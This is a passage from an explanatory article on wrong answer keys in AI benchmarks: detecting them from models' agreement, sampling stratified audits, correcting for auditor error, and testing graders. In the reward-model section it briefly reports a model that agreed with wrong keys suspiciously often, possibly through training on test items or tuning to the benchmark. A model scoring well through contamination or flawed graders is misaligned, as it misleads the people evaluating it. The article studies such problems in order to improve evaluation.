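Many of the wrong keys came from rules for building benchmarks automatically. In one item about business etiquette in Japan, the response marked as better includes the claim that women are expected to take the lead in meetings. The researchers attribute this key to an automated judge that favoured longer text.

Other benchmark builders had copied errors from older datasets, including GSM8K and MMLU-Pro (a harder successor to MMLU), so one mistake could reappear in many new items. The remaining faulty items had no single best answer. For example, two responses correctly find an angle of 37°, one in a short paragraph and the other in numbered steps, and the key marks the paragraph as better.

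The method flagged a larger share of hard items than easy ones on one benchmark but not on another. On MATH, which has competition problems in five difficulty levels, it flagged 0.7% of the easiest level and 0.2% of the hardest, although these are only three and two items. On the chat questions of RM-Bench, which pairs a good response with one containing deliberate errors, it flagged 15% of the easy set and 32% of the hard set. Some RM-Bench pairs contrast a very brief correct response with a detailed but flawed one, and the detailed one may still be more useful. If such pairs are common in the hard set, part of its difficulty comes from doubtful keys.

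#### A model that agreed with wrong keys

A *reward model* scores the responses of other models, usually to guide their training. One of the six in the study, Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, agreed with the key on 78% of the detected mislabels in the preference benchmarks, compared with 38% for its peers. A model that judges well should disagree with most wrong keys, so this result looks similar to that of the coding models that passed nearly impossible tasks.

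Skywork's developers trained it on 40 million pairs of responses from public datasets, which may have included the test items or very similar ones. They may also have tuned it until it did well on these benchmarks. It's impossible to tell from the answers alone whether either happened, since a model could also share a benchmark's preferences for innocent reasons. But a developer can also keep a list of known faulty items and check whether a model agrees with the wrong keys suspiciously often.

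### Sound questions that look faulty

Strong models sometimes do worse than weak ones on a question with a correct key. For example, weak models might guess among four options and pass 25% of the time, while stronger models know enough to be drawn to a plausible wrong option and pass 5% of the time. Pass rates then fall as models get stronger, just as they do when the key is wrong. Land and Bikel acknowledge that no analysis of right and wrong answers can separate the two cases, so a flag based on this pattern justifies reading the item but not changing its key.

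Such traps should be rarer on easy questions, which strong models can answer correctly. On very hard questions, strong models may only be better at reaching plausible wrong answers. A falling curve is therefore weaker evidence of a wrong key until some models can solve the question.

### Earlier detectors

Methods for detecting wrong labels predate today's language models, but most required training a classifier on the data. Northcutt and colleagues used one such method, confident learning, to count label errors in ten datasets. Another, dataset cartography, tracks the probability a classifier assigns to each item's given label during training and how much that probability varies. Mislabelled items tend to be those whose labels keep a low probability throughout. Neither method works well for a modern exam, which may have only a few hundred questions and no training set.

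Zhang, Cai and Chen (2025), in *Beyond the Singular*, adapted the idea to a language model by having Llama 3.1 70B answer each GSM8K question 50 times. They picked out 18 questions on which the model was right at most 10% of the time yet gave very consistent answers. Eight of the 18 (44%) turned out to be mislabelled or ambiguous. That share is several times GSM8K's overall noise rate, but the other ten were apparently questions that the model reliably got wrong.

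### Agreement on an answer that isn't the key

When every model fails a question, its discrimination cannot be estimated, but agreement between the models' answers still gives some information about it. If twelve models all fail a question and give twelve different answers, the question is probably just hard for them. If all twelve give the same answer, either the key is wrong or the models share a mistake.

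Three quantities determine which is more likely:

- p is the noise rate, here the share of items with a wrong key.
- x is the chance that the models converge on the true answer when the key is wrong.
- y is the chance that they converge on one wrong answer when the key is right.

A share px of all items have a wrong key and agreement on the true answer. A share (1 − p)y have a correct key and a shared mistake. If the models agree on an answer that isn't the key, the chance that the key is wrong is therefore

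px / (px + (1 − p)y).

(This leaves out the case where the key and the models are both wrong in different ways.)

In a set of 1,000 questions with p = 0.02, x = 0.9 and y = 0.001, 20 questions have wrong keys, and the models agree on the true answer to 18 of them. They also share a mistake on about one of the 980 correctly keyed questions. So when the models agree on an answer that differs from the key, the key is wrong in about 18 of 19 cases, or 95%. If p is 0.1 and x and y are both 0.2, the models agree on the true answer to 20 of the 100 wrongly keyed questions and share a mistake on 180 of the 900 correctly keyed ones. The key is then wrong in only 20 of 200 cases, or 10%. This equals the noise rate because agreement provides no evidence of a wrong key when x equals y.

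The second benchmark has five times as many wrong keys as the first, but agreement is much less useful there. Its usefulness depends mostly on the ratio of x to y. Agreement makes a wrong key more likely than not only if x/y exceeds (1 − p)/p, where p is the noise rate. This threshold is 49 at a noise rate of 2% and 9 at 10%.

### Twelve models against MMLU

Liang Yue and Eric Vance's MMLU preprint of December 2026 is the strongest evidence that agreement among models can identify a wrong key. According to EconoTimes, they gave 5,406 questions to twelve models, four each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. On 69 questions, all twelve models chose the same answer and it differed from the key. The key was wrong on 63 of these and the researchers could not settle the other six, so agreement correctly identified a wrong key in between 91% and 100% of these cases.

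The models' shared answer also matched the researchers' judgment of the correct answer on 61 of the 63 questions. Of the remaining two, one had no fully correct option, and on the other, experts chose a different option from the models.

The results give rough values for x and y. MMLU-Redux, the expert review by Gema and colleagues, had already corrected 85 keys among these questions. All twelve models had opposed the old key on only 34 of them, so x is about 0.4, less than half the value in the first example above. The models made a unanimous mistake on at most six of roughly 5,300 correctly keyed questions, so y is at most about 0.001. Agreement was reliable because the models almost never shared a mistake, but an auditor who read only the 69 disputed questions would have missed 51 of the 85 known errors, or 60%.

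A rule that requires unanimity misses a wrong key if even one model gives the keyed answer. A looser rule would catch more wrong keys, but it would also flag more questions on which the models share a mistake. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of cybersecurity benchmarks, flagged a question when at least half of the models chose the same answer other than the key. Only 84 of its 1,140 flags were unanimous. An automated verifier checked flagged questions and judged the key wrong in 23.8% of them. Two people reviewed 50 of the verifier's verdicts and confirmed 46.

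The next table sets these results beside those from GSM8K and from the twelve-model medical audit.

| Study | Who agreed on a non-key answer | Subject | Flags with a confirmed fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yue and Vance, reported by EconoTimes | All twelve models, from three companies | General exam questions | 91–100% |
| Nananukul and Kejriwal | At least eight of twelve models, none of them right | Medicine | 63% |
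| Zhang and colleagues | One model, over 50 attempts | School mathematics | 44% |
| *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* | At least half of the models | Cybersecurity | 24% |

The studies count different things as faults. The medical and school mathematics figures include ambiguous questions, while the MMLU figure covers only wrong keys. AI models judged which medical questions were faulty. The subjects and models differ too, so the table can't isolate the effect of any one condition. Still, the rule with the best result required all twelve models, which came from several companies, to agree.

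### Shared mistakes

If models made mistakes independently, several models would be unlikely to give the same wrong answer. For example, three models that all miss a four-option question and choose at random among the three wrong options would pick the same one one time in nine.

Real models that are marked wrong pick the same option far more often than they would by choosing at random. Degtiarev, Gromova and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs*, tested three models on MMStar, a set of 1,500 four-option questions about images. When two models were both marked wrong on a question, they had picked the same option 64–74% of the time. Shuffling the answers across questions lowered this to 26–27%. If every pair among three models marked wrong agrees 70% of the time, all three must agree at least 55% of the time, five times the rate under random choice.

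Some of this agreement comes from wrong keys, because two models that give the correct answer to a wrongly keyed question are counted as making the same mistake. The figures therefore overstate how often the models actually make the same mistake. Distinguishing real shared mistakes from wrong keys would require a check of the questions, which this study didn't include.

On 134 MMStar questions (8.9%), every model that gave a readable answer chose the same option, and it differed from the key. The researchers treat these questions as candidates for review, not confirmed errors. Candidates made up 11.6% and 14.4% of the questions in the two perception categories, but 4.4–6.8% in the mathematics and reasoning categories. The keys may be less accurate for perception questions, or the models may misread images in similar ways. The second explanation is hard to rule out because the comparison used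 only three models, two of them small.

The count is also sensitive to small programming choices. An earlier version of the team's software filled in missing model answers from the answer key, which created false agreement with the key. Fixing this multiplied the number of unanimous conflicts by eleven.

Shared mistakes often come from a common habit or assumption. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) reports that four models agreed on a genuinely wrong answer to four of 198 science problems, a y of about 0.02. In a physics problem about a rotating object, all four set up the accelerating phase the same way and got 2,500 revolutions instead of the key's 3,536, whereas careless slips would have produced scattered numbers.

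One of the paper's examples may be a faulty item instead. All four models answered 1,900 kJ per mole for an enthalpy of formation, and the key is 11.44 kJ per gram. The paper describes these as the same quantity in different units, so the models were right unless the question asked for a value per gram. If this item is one of the four, y falls to 0.015.

### One model agreeing with itself

Agreement among repeated answers from one model is much weaker evidence of a wrong key than agreement among different models, because every attempt draws on the same knowledge and gaps. Wang, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Unanimously Wrong*, sampled eight answers to each medical question from Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model. On MedQA, a set of medical board exam questions, all eight answers agreed on 746 questions (59%). The shared answer differed from the key on 100 of these (13.4%).

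On MedXpertQA, which has expert-level questions, 79.0% of the unanimous answers were marked wrong. The system did little better than guessing on this benchmark, so shared misconceptions are a far more plausible explanation than hundreds of wrong keys. But the study did not audit the keys, so some answers marked wrong on either benchmark may be right.

The 100 unanimous misses on MedQA are about 8% of its questions, while twelve leading models shared at most one mistake per thousand questions on MMLU. The MedXpertQA result shows how unreliable agreement can be when a weak model answers questions beyond its ability. It doesn't contradict Yue and Vance, because the models' strength, their variety and the subject all differ.

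The reasons behind a unanimous answer give some further evidence of whether it is right. Wang's team asked the model to search for evidence against its unanimous answer and then answer again. It abandoned wrong answers 14.0–26.5% of the time and right ones 3.3–5.5% of the time. An answer the model keeps is therefore somewhat more trustworthy, but the model also kept most of its wrong answers.

Discussion between models makes their agreement less informative. *Multi-agent LLM consultation increases agreement but weakens it as a deferral signal* (2026) tested this on 11,094 medical questions. After consultation, unanimous votes rose from 67.6% to 94.2% of questions for Qwen3-32B, and unanimous wrong answers rose from 14.8% to 27.0%. Before consultation, a randomly chosen right answer had more agreement than a randomly chosen wrong one 64.7% of the time, counting ties as half. Afterwards, the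 figure was 53.3%, close to the 50% expected by chance.

That study listed 192 questions, or 1.7%, as possible label errors. For each one, it collected 27 answers from three models, using three different methods, and at least 90% of them chose the same option other than the key. Qwen3-32B's answers alone were unanimous against the key on almost nine times as many questions. Requiring different models to agree removes many of the conflicts that come from one model's misconceptions.

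### Agreement as questions get harder

Agreement among models is weaker evidence of a wrong key on harder questions, because models find the true answer less often, which lowers x, and more of them make the same plausible mistake, which raises y. The next table uses the formula to show the effect of y alone. It keeps x at 0.4, the value from MMLU, and takes y from three of the studies above.

| y | Where the value comes from | Chance of a wrong key if p is 5% | If p is 10% |
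|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | Twelve leading models on MMLU | 95% | 98% |
| 0.02 | Four models on science problems | 51% | 69% |
| 0.08 | One small model, eight answers each, on MedQA | 21% | 36% |

If hard questions also have more wrong keys, that offsets part of the loss, as the last column shows, but a fall in x can cancel the benefit. When p is 10%, y is 0.02 and x is 0.1, the chance of a wrong key is 36%, lower than the 51% for the less noisy benchmark in the middle row.

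On school and undergraduate questions, it is therefore good evidence of a wrong key when a dozen strong models from different developers all give the same answer and it differs from the key. On expert-level questions, such agreement is a reason to review the question soon. Agreement among repeated attempts by one weak model is hardly evidence. These categories depend on the models as much as on the questions. An expert-level question that today's best models can reliably solve behaves like an easy one, with a high x and a low y.

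An auditor can estimate y for a set of models by giving them questions of similar difficulty, with keys that specialists have independently verified, and counting how often the models agree on a wrong answer. If twelve models shared no mistakes on 100 such questions, y could still plausibly be as high as about 0.03, so a small test can't establish the very low rate that made the MMLU flags reliable.

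Neither pattern helps when every model fails an item and their answers vary widely. A wrong key on such an item stays hidden until a specialist solves the problem or better models become available. Land and Bikel's method is easy to rerun with new models because it needs only their answers and the old table.

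## How should an audit be sampled and scored?

An audit meant to measure label noise should randomly sample both items the models passed and items they failed. The answer patterns in the previous section help auditors find faults quickly, but checking only the most suspicious items gives neither a noise rate nor a fair correction to a model's score.

### Audits of failures only

An audit of only the items that models fail can't show that faulty items are more common among failures. Suppose every model fails 100 of a benchmark's 1,000 items, and auditors find that 60 of those 100 are faulty. The rate among the other 900 could still be 1% or 60%. *Beyond Accuracy*, the study of statistics exams, has this limitation.

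Repairing only the failed items also inflates scores. Auditors who read only failures turn false rejections into passes but miss the false acceptances, which are among the passes. The repaired score is therefore too high by the share of items that were falsely accepted.

A model that answers by flipping a coin scores 50% on 1,000 yes-or-no questions, 100 of which have a wrong answer key. Its 500 failures include 50 of the questions with wrong keys. If auditors check only the failures and correct those 50 keys, the model's score rises to 55%, although its true accuracy is still 50%. The same procedure gives a model that is right 95% of the time a score of 95.5%. The corrected scores are therefore 40.5 points apart, while the true gap is 45 points.

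The bias is smaller if auditors read every item that at least one of many models failed, as Vendrow and colleagues did. Auditors then miss a wrong key only if every model's answer matched it.

Laboratories make the same mistake when they evaluate a new medical test by retesting only the samples on which it disagrees with the reference test. *Verification of the ProPneumo-1 assay for the simultaneous detection of Mycoplasma pneumoniae* did this for a test that detects two kinds of bacteria. For one of them, retesting raised the share of infected samples that the test caught from 91% to 100%, and the share of uninfected samples that it cleared from 96% to 100%. Any mistakes that the two tests shared still counted as successes. *Multicenter evaluation of the BIOFIRE Joint Infection Panel* took the safer approach of investigating the disagreements and reporting the findings without recalculating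 the test's performance.

Relabelling a whole benchmark can reveal model errors that the original labels hid. *RePOPE* (2025) relabelled POPE, a benchmark that asks whether an object appears in a photograph. On one part of the benchmark, the number of objects wrongly reported as present then almost doubled for most models. The original labels had marked many of those answers correct, so an audit of only the answers marked wrong would have missed them.

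### A stratified audit

A *stratified* audit splits the items into groups, samples each group separately and weights the results by group size. To find out whether noise is higher where models fail, the auditors can proceed as follows:

1. Fix the set of models and their results, and write down what will count as a fault.
2. Group the items by how many models passed them. A small audit can use three groups: failed by all, mixed, and passed by all.
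3. Draw items at random from every group, including the one that all models passed.
4. Shuffle the drawn items into one list. Don't tell the auditors which group an item came from or how any model answered it.
5. Ask each auditor to answer the item before seeing the key, and send disagreements to another specialist.
6. Multiply each group's share of faulty items by the group's size, add the results, and divide by the size of the benchmark.

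Here is an example with 1,000 items.

| Group | Items | Audited | Faulty among those audited | Estimated faulty in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failed by all models | 100 | 100 | 60 | 60 |
| Mixed | 300 | 60 | 6 | 30 |
| Passed by all models | 600 | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Whole benchmark | 1,000 | 220 | 66 | 90 |

The estimated noise rate is 90 in 1,000, or 9%, compared with 60% among the items that every model failed. Dividing 66 by 220 would give 30%, which is far too high because the auditors read every item in the worst group and only a tenth of the items in the best one.

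A group can contain faulty items even if a sample of 60 has none. If 30 of the 600 items (5%) were faulty, a random sample of 60 would miss them all about 4% of the time. The group's fault rate could plausibly be close to 5%, which would raise the overall estimate from 9% to 12%. As a rule of thumb, the upper limit on the fault rate after n clean items is about 3/n, so lowering it to 1% would take about 300 clean items.

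*On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation* (2026) used this kind of sample to recheck an audit of a cybersecurity benchmark. Reviewers rechecked 90 of the audit's 1,400 verdicts, without seeing the original verdicts first, and changed two. Both were in a group of 149 from which the reviewers had sampled 25. Weighting by group size gives an error rate of (149/1,400) × (2/25), or 0.85%, compared with 2.2% unweighted. The paper does not treat 0.85% as an upper limit, because groups with no observed errors may still contain some.

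#### Hiding the answers

People tend to accept an answer they are shown. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026), in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, asked people to name objects in photographs with and without a suggested class. On some datasets the suggestion made people noticeably more likely to choose that class, but on KITTI, a set of street scenes, it had little or no effect. Showing auditors the models' answers could likewise make them more likely to accept those answers. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) acknowledges this weakness in its own labelling form, which displayed an AI judge's verdict.

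In the audit for *HEART-Bench* (2026), a test of whether models make decisions that fit a given character, three experts worked without seeing the answer key and independently chose the keyed answer on 157 of 176 items. A fourth expert, who knew the key, reviewed the other 19 and approved the key every time. Some of those approvals may reflect a tendency to accept an answer that is already given.

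#### Corrected scores

The same weights give a corrected score for each model. Suppose that all the faults in the example are wrong keys and that one model originally passed 800 items, 200 of them in the mixed group. In the group that every model failed, this model had given the right answer to 40 of the 60 faulty items, which adds 40 passes. Among the six faulty items in the mixed sample, two of its failures become passes and three of its passes become failures. The net loss of one pass in the sample scales to five in the whole group, because the auditors read one item in five. The corrected score is 800 + 40 − 5 = 835, or 83.5%.

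If the auditors had corrected only failures, they would have added ten passes for the mixed group instead of subtracting five, and the score would be 85%. Wrong keys among the items that every model passed could only lower the score, and 30 of them would bring it down to 80.5%. This group is therefore a large source of uncertainty, even though it looked clean.

### Stratified audits in practice

In *BioEVAL*, Ye, Chandran Suja and colleagues (2026) carried out part of such an audit on 380 multiple-choice questions about bioengineering. They took the 20 questions that the fewest of 21 models answered correctly and 20 that all 21 answered correctly, shuffled them into one list and sent it to experts. The experts wanted to revise or remove 16 of the 20 hardest questions and 5 of the 20 easy ones, a difference that chance would rarely produce. They often objected to unclear phrases such as "least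 important" or to questions with more than one defensible answer.

The experts wanted changes to a quarter of the questions that every model had passed, whereas the AI auditor of medical questions faulted none of 60. The standards differ, since a question can need better wording even when its answer key is correct. But the experts' finding is still a good reason not to assume that questions every model passes are free of problems.

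Nobody audited the 340 questions in between, so this audit can't give a noise rate for the benchmark. The audit also affected the scores, because the team dropped the 21 faulted questions. The best model scored 90% on the remaining 359. If it had failed all 16 dropped hard questions and passed the five easy ones, its score on the full set would have been about 86%.

Checking labels that nobody suspects can considerably change an estimate of label accuracy. *SynthAVE* (Scarinci, Negri and colleagues, 2026) used 21 AI judges to check 12,726 automatically generated labels for products in an online shop. Experts reviewed the 1,416 labels that most judges rejected and found 946 errors, which implied that 92.6% of all labels were correct. An expert then checked 400 of the accepted labels, 100 that the judges had accepted unanimously and 300 on which they had split, and found 12 errors, all in the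 split group. Weighted by group size, this gives an estimated error rate of 2.4% among the accepted labels. That is about 270 errors, more than a fifth of the total, and it lowers the estimated accuracy of the original labels to 90.5%.

*Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) reached a similar conclusion about AI labels on LinkedIn job postings, where missed postings distorted the results more than false alarms did. The paper recommends always reading some unflagged records, because nobody can tell beforehand which kind of error matters more.

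### Auditors who make mistakes

An auditor's *sensitivity* is the share of faulty items that the auditor flags, and *specificity* is the share of sound items that the auditor leaves alone. The flagged items include real faults and false alarms:

flag rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity).

Solving for the true rate gives the correction that Edwards and colleagues applied to HIV tests:

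true rate = (flag rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Suppose the auditors in the example have a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 97%. In the group that every model failed, they flagged 60%, so the true rate is (0.60 + 0.97 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.97 − 1) = 0.57/0.77, or 74%. In the mixed group, they flagged 10%, and the same formula gives a true rate of 9%, because missed faults and false alarms nearly cancel out.

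In the group that all models passed, a flag rate of zero gives an estimate of −4%, which is impossible. Auditors with 97% specificity would raise about two false alarms in 60 sound items on average. These raised none, either by luck or because they make fewer mistakes on easy items. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which applied the formula to an AI classifier with a specificity of 91/94, set negative estimates to zero.

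Guo applied the correction to the half of ImageNet-Hard that doesn't come from ImageNet. Dividing the volunteer's 41% by a sensitivity of 10/14 gives 57%. The 95% interval is wide, from 40% to 90%, largely because 14 known errors are too few to measure sensitivity well.

Small calibration samples can make the correction useless. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, specificity on one set of films was estimated from three examples, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero. The correction is also unstable when an auditor is barely better than chance, because the denominator is close to zero. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, Zhang and Martinez (2025) measured a denominator of only 0.09 for the smallest of seven models that judged answers. At that value, a one-point error in the flag rate becomes an error of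 about 11 points in the corrected rate.

#### Sensitivity on hard items

Using a single sensitivity for the whole benchmark can give badly wrong results, because auditors may miss more faults on hard items. If sensitivity is 65% instead of 80% for items that every model failed, the corrected fault rate for those items is 92%, not 74%.

Error rates measured on one set of items may not apply to another. Guo corrected the AI judges' 4% estimate for ImageNet-A using the judges' error rates on ImageNet photographs. The corrected estimate was between 0% and 3%, even further from the volunteer's 10%.

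Sensitivity doesn't always fall with difficulty, though. *SALUS* (Zhou, Colaco and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI system built to find faults in BIRD, a benchmark in which models translate questions into database queries. The system caught 83 of 90 faults in simple tasks, 54 of 58 in moderate ones and 17 of 18 in challenging ones. Sensitivity depended more on the type of fault. The system caught 95% of incorrect queries but only four of seven faults caused by inconsistent data, because all the models it relied on used the same flawed data.

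To measure sensitivity in each group, auditors need items that specialists have already found faulty. Replacing correct answer keys with wrong ones takes less work but may overstate sensitivity. Penquitt and colleagues report that automated methods that do well on artificial label errors do poorly on real ones.

The best mix of known sound and known faulty items depends on the group's noise rate. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula for the uncertainty of a corrected rate. With this formula and the sensitivity and specificity above, the best mix for a group with 9% noise is about four sound items for every faulty one, because most of the uncertainty comes from false alarms. For a group with 74% noise, it is almost seven faulty items for every sound one.

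### AI auditors

Like the auditor of the medical questions, an AI auditor may share the misconceptions of the models being tested. It may then object to correct keys on items the models failed and accept wrong keys on items they passed.

These two errors can make equally noisy groups of items look different. Suppose that 10% of the items every model failed are faulty, and so are 10% of the items every model passed. Among the failed items, the AI auditor catches 95% of faults but wrongly flags 20% of correct keys, so it flags 27.5% of items in total. Among the passed items, it catches only 30% of faults and wrongly flags 1% of correct keys, so it flags 3.9%. The failed items appear about seven times as noisy as the passed ones, although the true rates are equal.

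*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' errors are more strongly correlated when the models are accurate or come from the same developer. But choosing an auditor from another company may not help much, because *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that the errors of AI judges from different providers were about as correlated as those of judges from the same provider. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), models checked answers to questions about medical images, and the odds of a wrong verdict were 56 times higher when the answer was wrong than when it was right. So the models mostly erred by accepting wrong answers, which an audit needs its checker to catch.

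Adding AI judges, or repeating one model's judgments, provides less evidence than the same number of independent judgments would. Scarinci and colleagues estimate that their 21 judges, three versions of each of seven models, were worth about 2.6 independent votes. Zhang and Martinez found that ten repeated judgments from one model contained as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones on the main part of their test.

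An audit can still use AI if people check a random sample of the AI's verdicts in every group, including items it didn't flag. The correction formula can't replace that check, because when the AI flags nothing, the formula gives an estimate of zero or less, whatever the AI's sensitivity. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), an AI judge flagged nothing in a batch of conversations where people had confirmed 23 defects.

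### Audit budgets

For a simple random audit of a large benchmark, *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) gives the number of human checks as

checks needed = r(1 − r) / s²,

where r is the rate being measured and s is the target standard error. At a noise rate of 9%, a standard error of two percentage points takes about 205 checks, and one point takes about 820.

Stratifying makes better use of the same number of checks. To estimate the overall rate as precisely as possible, auditors should sample each group in proportion to its size times √(r(1 − r)), where r is now the group's own fault rate. Large groups and groups whose verdicts are hardest to predict then get more checks. The next table compares three ways to spend 220 checks on the example benchmark. It assumes that the three groups have true fault rates of 60%, 10% and 2% and that auditors make no mistakes.

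| Plan | Failed by all | Mixed | Passed by all | Standard error (points) | Faulty items found, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample of the whole benchmark | 22 | 66 | 132 | 1.8 | 22 |
| The example above | 100 | 60 | 60 | 1.5 | 67 |
| Size times √(r(1 − r)) | 48 | 89 | 83 | 1.3 | 39 |

The last plan estimates the noise rate most precisely but finds far fewer faulty items than the second. Auditors who also want to repair the benchmark may reasonably accept the slightly larger error and read every item that all models failed.

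Auditors can use the same approach with items that a statistical method has flagged. *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards* (2026) did this with model outputs that might have been copied from training data. The paper's reviewers read the 23 most suspicious outputs from one model and a random 20 of the other 61. Each output in the random sample counted as 61/20, or about three, in the estimate.

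#### When to stop

An ordinary 95% interval is valid only if the auditors choose the sample size in advance. If they recalculate it after every item and stop as soon as the result looks good, it will miss the true rate more than 5% of the time, because each recalculation is another chance to be misled. A *confidence sequence* is a series of intervals, one after each audited item, with at least a 95% chance that all of them contain the true rate, so the auditors can stop whenever they like.

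One way to build such a sequence is through imaginary bets. To test whether the noise rate could be 20%, a gambler bets that it is lower, at odds that would be fair if it were exactly 20%. If the rate is 20%, the gambler has at most a 1 in 40 chance of multiplying the starting money by 40, however long the betting continues. If the money grows that much, the auditors rule out 20%. A second gambler bets that the rate is higher, which raises the maximum chance of error to 5%. The interval contains all the rates that the auditors have not ruled out.

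*Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (Lin, Krever and colleagues, 2026) combined this method with the sampling rule from the last row of the table. The system predicts each group's error rate from the audits so far and updates the allocation as results come in. It also reserves part of the sample for all groups in proportion to their size. Without that reserve, a group with no faults in its first few items might get no further checks.

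In a test on 33,403 species labels for wildlife in Kenya, the system needed a median of 603 expert checks to estimate the error rate to within two percentage points. An older confidence sequence needed 4,021. Most of the reduction came from the new confidence sequence, which needed only 814 checks with purely random sampling.

Choosing which items to check helped less on relabelled ImageNet photographs, where the system needed 1,394 checks and random sampling needed 1,539. Lin and colleagues note that the gains are small when uncertainty is similar across groups. Being able to stop at any time also requires more checks. A conventional interval with a fixed sample size would have needed 748 on the same photographs, although that figure relies on an approximation and on knowing the true variance beforehand. If auditors can choose a sample size in advance, the conventional method may need fewer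 checks. Lin and colleagues also treat the experts' labels as correct, so their intervals don't allow for auditor error.

### A random sample of BIRD

Zhou and colleagues also audited BIRD by hand, with a sample that didn't depend on any model's results. They randomly drew 200 of the 1,534 tasks in its development set and checked that the mix of difficulty levels and databases was similar to that of the full set. Two doctoral students reviewed each task independently, and two professors settled the students' disagreements.

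The auditors found 68 faulty tasks, or 34%, with a 95% interval of roughly 27% to 41%. One faulty task requires the account numbers of all clients who meet certain conditions, but its reference query returns only one account when several qualify. Of the 68 faults, 47 remained in the expert revision that BIRD's maintainers had published in November 2025.

Other audits of the same development set found fault rates from 7% to 50%, partly because they used different methods and definitions of a fault. Random sampling can't settle what counts as a fault, but it rules out the choice of tasks as a source of bias. It also lets anyone with model results for these 200 tasks sort them by how many models solved them and compare the fault rates of passed and failed items.

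## How should benchmarks be built and scores reported?

Benchmark builders should rate each question's difficulty before they run any model on it, then publish a noise rate for each level of difficulty next to the scores. Readers could then tell whether a level is hard or its labels were badly checked. Both steps take money and specialists' time, while using models to pick out the hard questions costs very little.

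### Difficulty ratings that don't depend on models

Benchmark builders can measure difficulty without relying on the answer key by using expert ratings, the time people take to solve a question, or the difficulty level its writer intended. The share of people whose answers match the key is less useful because a wrong key lowers it.

The drawback is that many items will be too easy for the models. If models pass 80% of the items, a builder has to pay for 2,500 items to get 500 that the models fail.

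A builder who can't check every candidate question can screen for those that models get wrong and check all of the survivors. Suppose that 5% of 10,000 candidates are faulty, and that the screen keeps 1,000 candidates, including 80% of the faulty ones. Then 400 of the 1,000 survivors are faulty, and checkers can find most of the pool's faulty questions by reading a tenth of it. They should answer each question before they see its key. Checking about a hundred randomly chosen rejects also helps, because the builder can't estimate the original pool's error rate from the survivors alone.

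### Humanity's First Exam

Humanity's First Exam, the test of elementary tasks by Kelly and colleagues at Google, selected questions that models got wrong and then checked those questions. At least one of five models had to fail each original question, or seed, at least once in four tries. The team then wrote four variants of each seed, which a model also had to fail. That left 315 families of five questions.

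Four people who had not written or reviewed a seed tried to solve it with pen and paper, without calculators or web searches. A reviewer compared their answers with the key and decided whether each mismatch was the person's mistake or a flaw in the question or key. The team kept a family only if at least three of the four people solved its seed, then audited the remaining families.

| Stage | Families left | Removed at this stage |
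|---|---|---|
| Complete families | 315 | |
| At least three of four people solve the seed | 251 | 64 (20.3%) |
| Audit for ambiguity, wrong keys, grading problems and variants that changed the task | 136 | 115 (45.8%) |

The agreement rule mostly removed questions because people made mistakes. The reviewer attributed 244 of the 248 wrong answers to human error and the other four to the question or key. So for at least 60 of the 64 rejected seeds, the reviewer attributed every wrong answer to human error. One question was about an event that never happened, and three of the four people answered with a real treaty.

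Agreement also missed many faults, since the audit later removed nearly half of the families that had passed. Some of those faults were in the grading or in the variants, which the four people never saw, so the counts don't give the share of seeds with wrong keys. Having four people solve one question doesn't replace checking the rest of the family and its grader.

The final benchmark has 544 questions, because the team also dropped one variant from each family. An AI judge, Claude Fable 5.2, later reviewed the answers that the grader had marked wrong for 18 models and found that only 3% might be right, so few correct answers still seem to be marked wrong. The judge was one of the 18 models, and it did not check whether the grader had accepted any wrong answers.

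### Agreement filters on hard tests

For a test of easy questions, it makes sense to discard sound questions that people get wrong, because they aren't easy. Even so, the filtering left three of the 23 planned categories, including date arithmetic, with no questions.

On a hard test, the same rule would remove many of the difficult items the test is meant to include. The table shows an invented example in which four specialists independently answer 1,000 items, and the builder keeps an item if at least three of them match the key.

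| Items | Number | Chance that a specialist matches the key | Items kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound, moderately hard | 450 | 80% | 369 |
| Sound, very hard | 450 | 30% | 38 |
| Faulty | 100 | 5% | 0 |

The rule removes all 100 faulty items but also 493 sound ones. The share of very hard items among the sound ones falls from half to 9%. The resulting benchmark has a correct answer key but is much easier than the builder intended.

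A better rule for hard tests is to review disputed items again. The builder in the example would send all 593 rejected items to another specialist, who would decide whether the key or the earlier answers were wrong. This is expensive, and some items will stay undecided, but it can keep very hard items in the test. Hard items with well-checked keys do exist, such as the 444 difficult ImageNet photographs whose labels two relabellings had confirmed, on which classifiers failed more than half the time.

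### Cheap tests of a grader

Benchmark builders can find some grading faults without a specialist by running the grader on an agent that does nothing and on a solution they know is correct. The grader accepts wrong answers if the idle agent passes, and it rejects correct ones if the known solution fails.

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reports that an agent that does nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks in τ-bench, a benchmark where AI agents handle requests from airline and shop customers. An agent based on GPT-4o passed fewer. In the tasks that the do-nothing agent passed, the customer wants something the rules forbid, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, and an agent passes if it leaves the booking system unchanged.

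Known solutions need to be re-run regularly, because software packages and websites change. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found faults in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, the command-line benchmark. Twelve of the 28 had broken after release because something outside the benchmark had changed. On OSWorld, which tests whether agents can operate a computer, Zhu and colleagues found that website changes had broken 13 of 46 browser tasks, lowering one agent's score on those 46 tasks by 28 points.

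When a known solution passes, this shows only that the grader accepts that solution. The grader may still reject other valid solutions, which can happen when the instructions don't match the tests. This mismatch was the most common fault in Terminal-Bench 2.0, present in 16 of the 28 tasks.

### Removing, repairing or accepting several answers

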